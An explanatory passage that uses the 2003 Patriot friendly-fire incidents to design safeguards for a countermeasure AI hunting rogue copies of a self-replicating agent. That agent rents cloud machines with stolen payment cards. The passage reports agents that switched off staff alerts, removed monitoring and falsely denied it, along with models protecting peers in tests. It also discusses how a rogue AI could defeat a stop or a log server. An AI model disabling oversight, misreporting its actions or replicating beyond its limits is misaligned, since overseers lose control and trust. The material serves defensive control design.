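The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can fire at incoming missiles and aircraft either automatically or with an operator's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in late March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen in total. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it, but nobody died.

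In the Tornado case, people approved the shot. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at the battery's radar, and the crew had about a minute to decide. British investigators found that the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Human approval adds little protection if the reviewer has no time and sees only what the tool displays.

In the F/A-18 case, the crew may have thought the system needed their approval to fire when it was already set to act first. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the order was to ready the launchers, not to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready. An operator should therefore make a tool's current level of authority obvious and hard to change by accident.

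The friendly-fire cases also show why a very low error rate may not be low enough. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, and the Iraqi air force flew none. The Patriots shot down two coalition aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. But they had few genuine targets. Official reviewers credited them with intercepting nine missiles, so two of the eleven things they shot down were friendly. A countermeasure AI searching for a few rogue copies among many legitimate ones would face the same problem.

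### A specification

The freight company's agent had 40 copies of itself on machines it rented from three cloud companies with stolen payment cards. Suppose the cloud companies agree to let the freight company use a countermeasure AI against the copies. The tool should meet six requirements. Each makes a particular failure less likely but also makes the tool somewhat slower or weaker.

| Requirement | Failure it addresses | Cost |
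|---|---|---|
| A list of permitted targets and means | The tool stops legitimate systems or uses harmful methods | It must wait for a person when it meets something the list doesn't cover |
| Access limited to what the list requires | The tool ignores the list, or an intruder takes it over | It can't improvise, even when that would help |
| An expiry date | The tool keeps running after the emergency | It may lapse while copies remain |
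| A model from a different family than the target's | The tool shares the target's blind spots or protects a copy of itself | The best available model may be ruled out |
| A complete log that the tool can't change | The tool hides or misreports what it did | Storage, a short delay before each action, and staff to read it |
| A separate stop that uses no AI | The tool misbehaves or changes sides | A false stop leaves the rogue copies unopposed |

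The freight company's list would name the accounts that used the stolen cards. It would allow the tool to save a machine's memory and then pause it, but not to delete anything. It should also limit the pace. If the tool pauses ten machines, waits ten minutes while staff check them, and then continues, it will reach all 40 in half an hour. If the copies doubled daily, fewer than one new copy would appear in that time. But if they doubled every ten minutes, the 30 copies left after the first batch would become 60 before the second, so the tool would need permission to go faster.

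Two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026 show why the tool's access and its log need protection from outside the tool. OpenAI told the Financial Times that one agent had switched off automatic alerts to staff. A few days later, an agent working on a different task removed a monitoring system and told staff it hadn't. Both agents had considered whether to leave the controls in place, but took standard coding instructions as permission to weaken them. Credentials without permission to change alerts or monitoring would have prevented both actions, and a log stored outside the second agent's control would have exposed its false report.

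The tool should send each record to the log before it acts, and should not act if the log is unavailable. This adds a fraction of a second to each action. It also lets a rogue AI halt the tool by attacking the log server, so the company needs a second log server elsewhere.

If the tool's credentials expire, someone has to decide regularly whether the emergency is still going on. The company could issue credentials that last 12 hours unless a manager renews them. If the manager forgets, the tool stops, but the machines it has already paused can stay paused.

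Choosing a different model family has the least certain benefit. It should reduce shared blind spots, though two companies may train their models on much of the same material. It may do little about reluctance to stop another AI, because the models in the peer-preservation tests protected a human colleague about as much as another AI. If the best model finds 95% of the copies and the best one from another family finds 90%, switching means missing four of the 40 copies instead of two. The company could use both, with the second model checking only the machines the first one cleared.

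The freight company could build the separate stop the way Control Room does, with ordinary software that refuses the tool's requests to its model. OpenAI put the check in its inference engines because they run a small amount of uniform code, while its research programs are numerous and change often. The freight company should likewise put the stop in code that the tool's own developers rarely change.

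The company also has to decide whether the machines stay paused when someone stops the tool. If stopping the tool ends the pauses, a rogue AI could free all its copies by triggering the stop. If the pauses last until a person lifts them, legitimate machines that the tool paused by mistake will stay down until staff find them in the log. Lasting pauses are the better choice here, because the rogue agent rented these machines with stolen cards and few legitimate customers are likely to be waiting for them.
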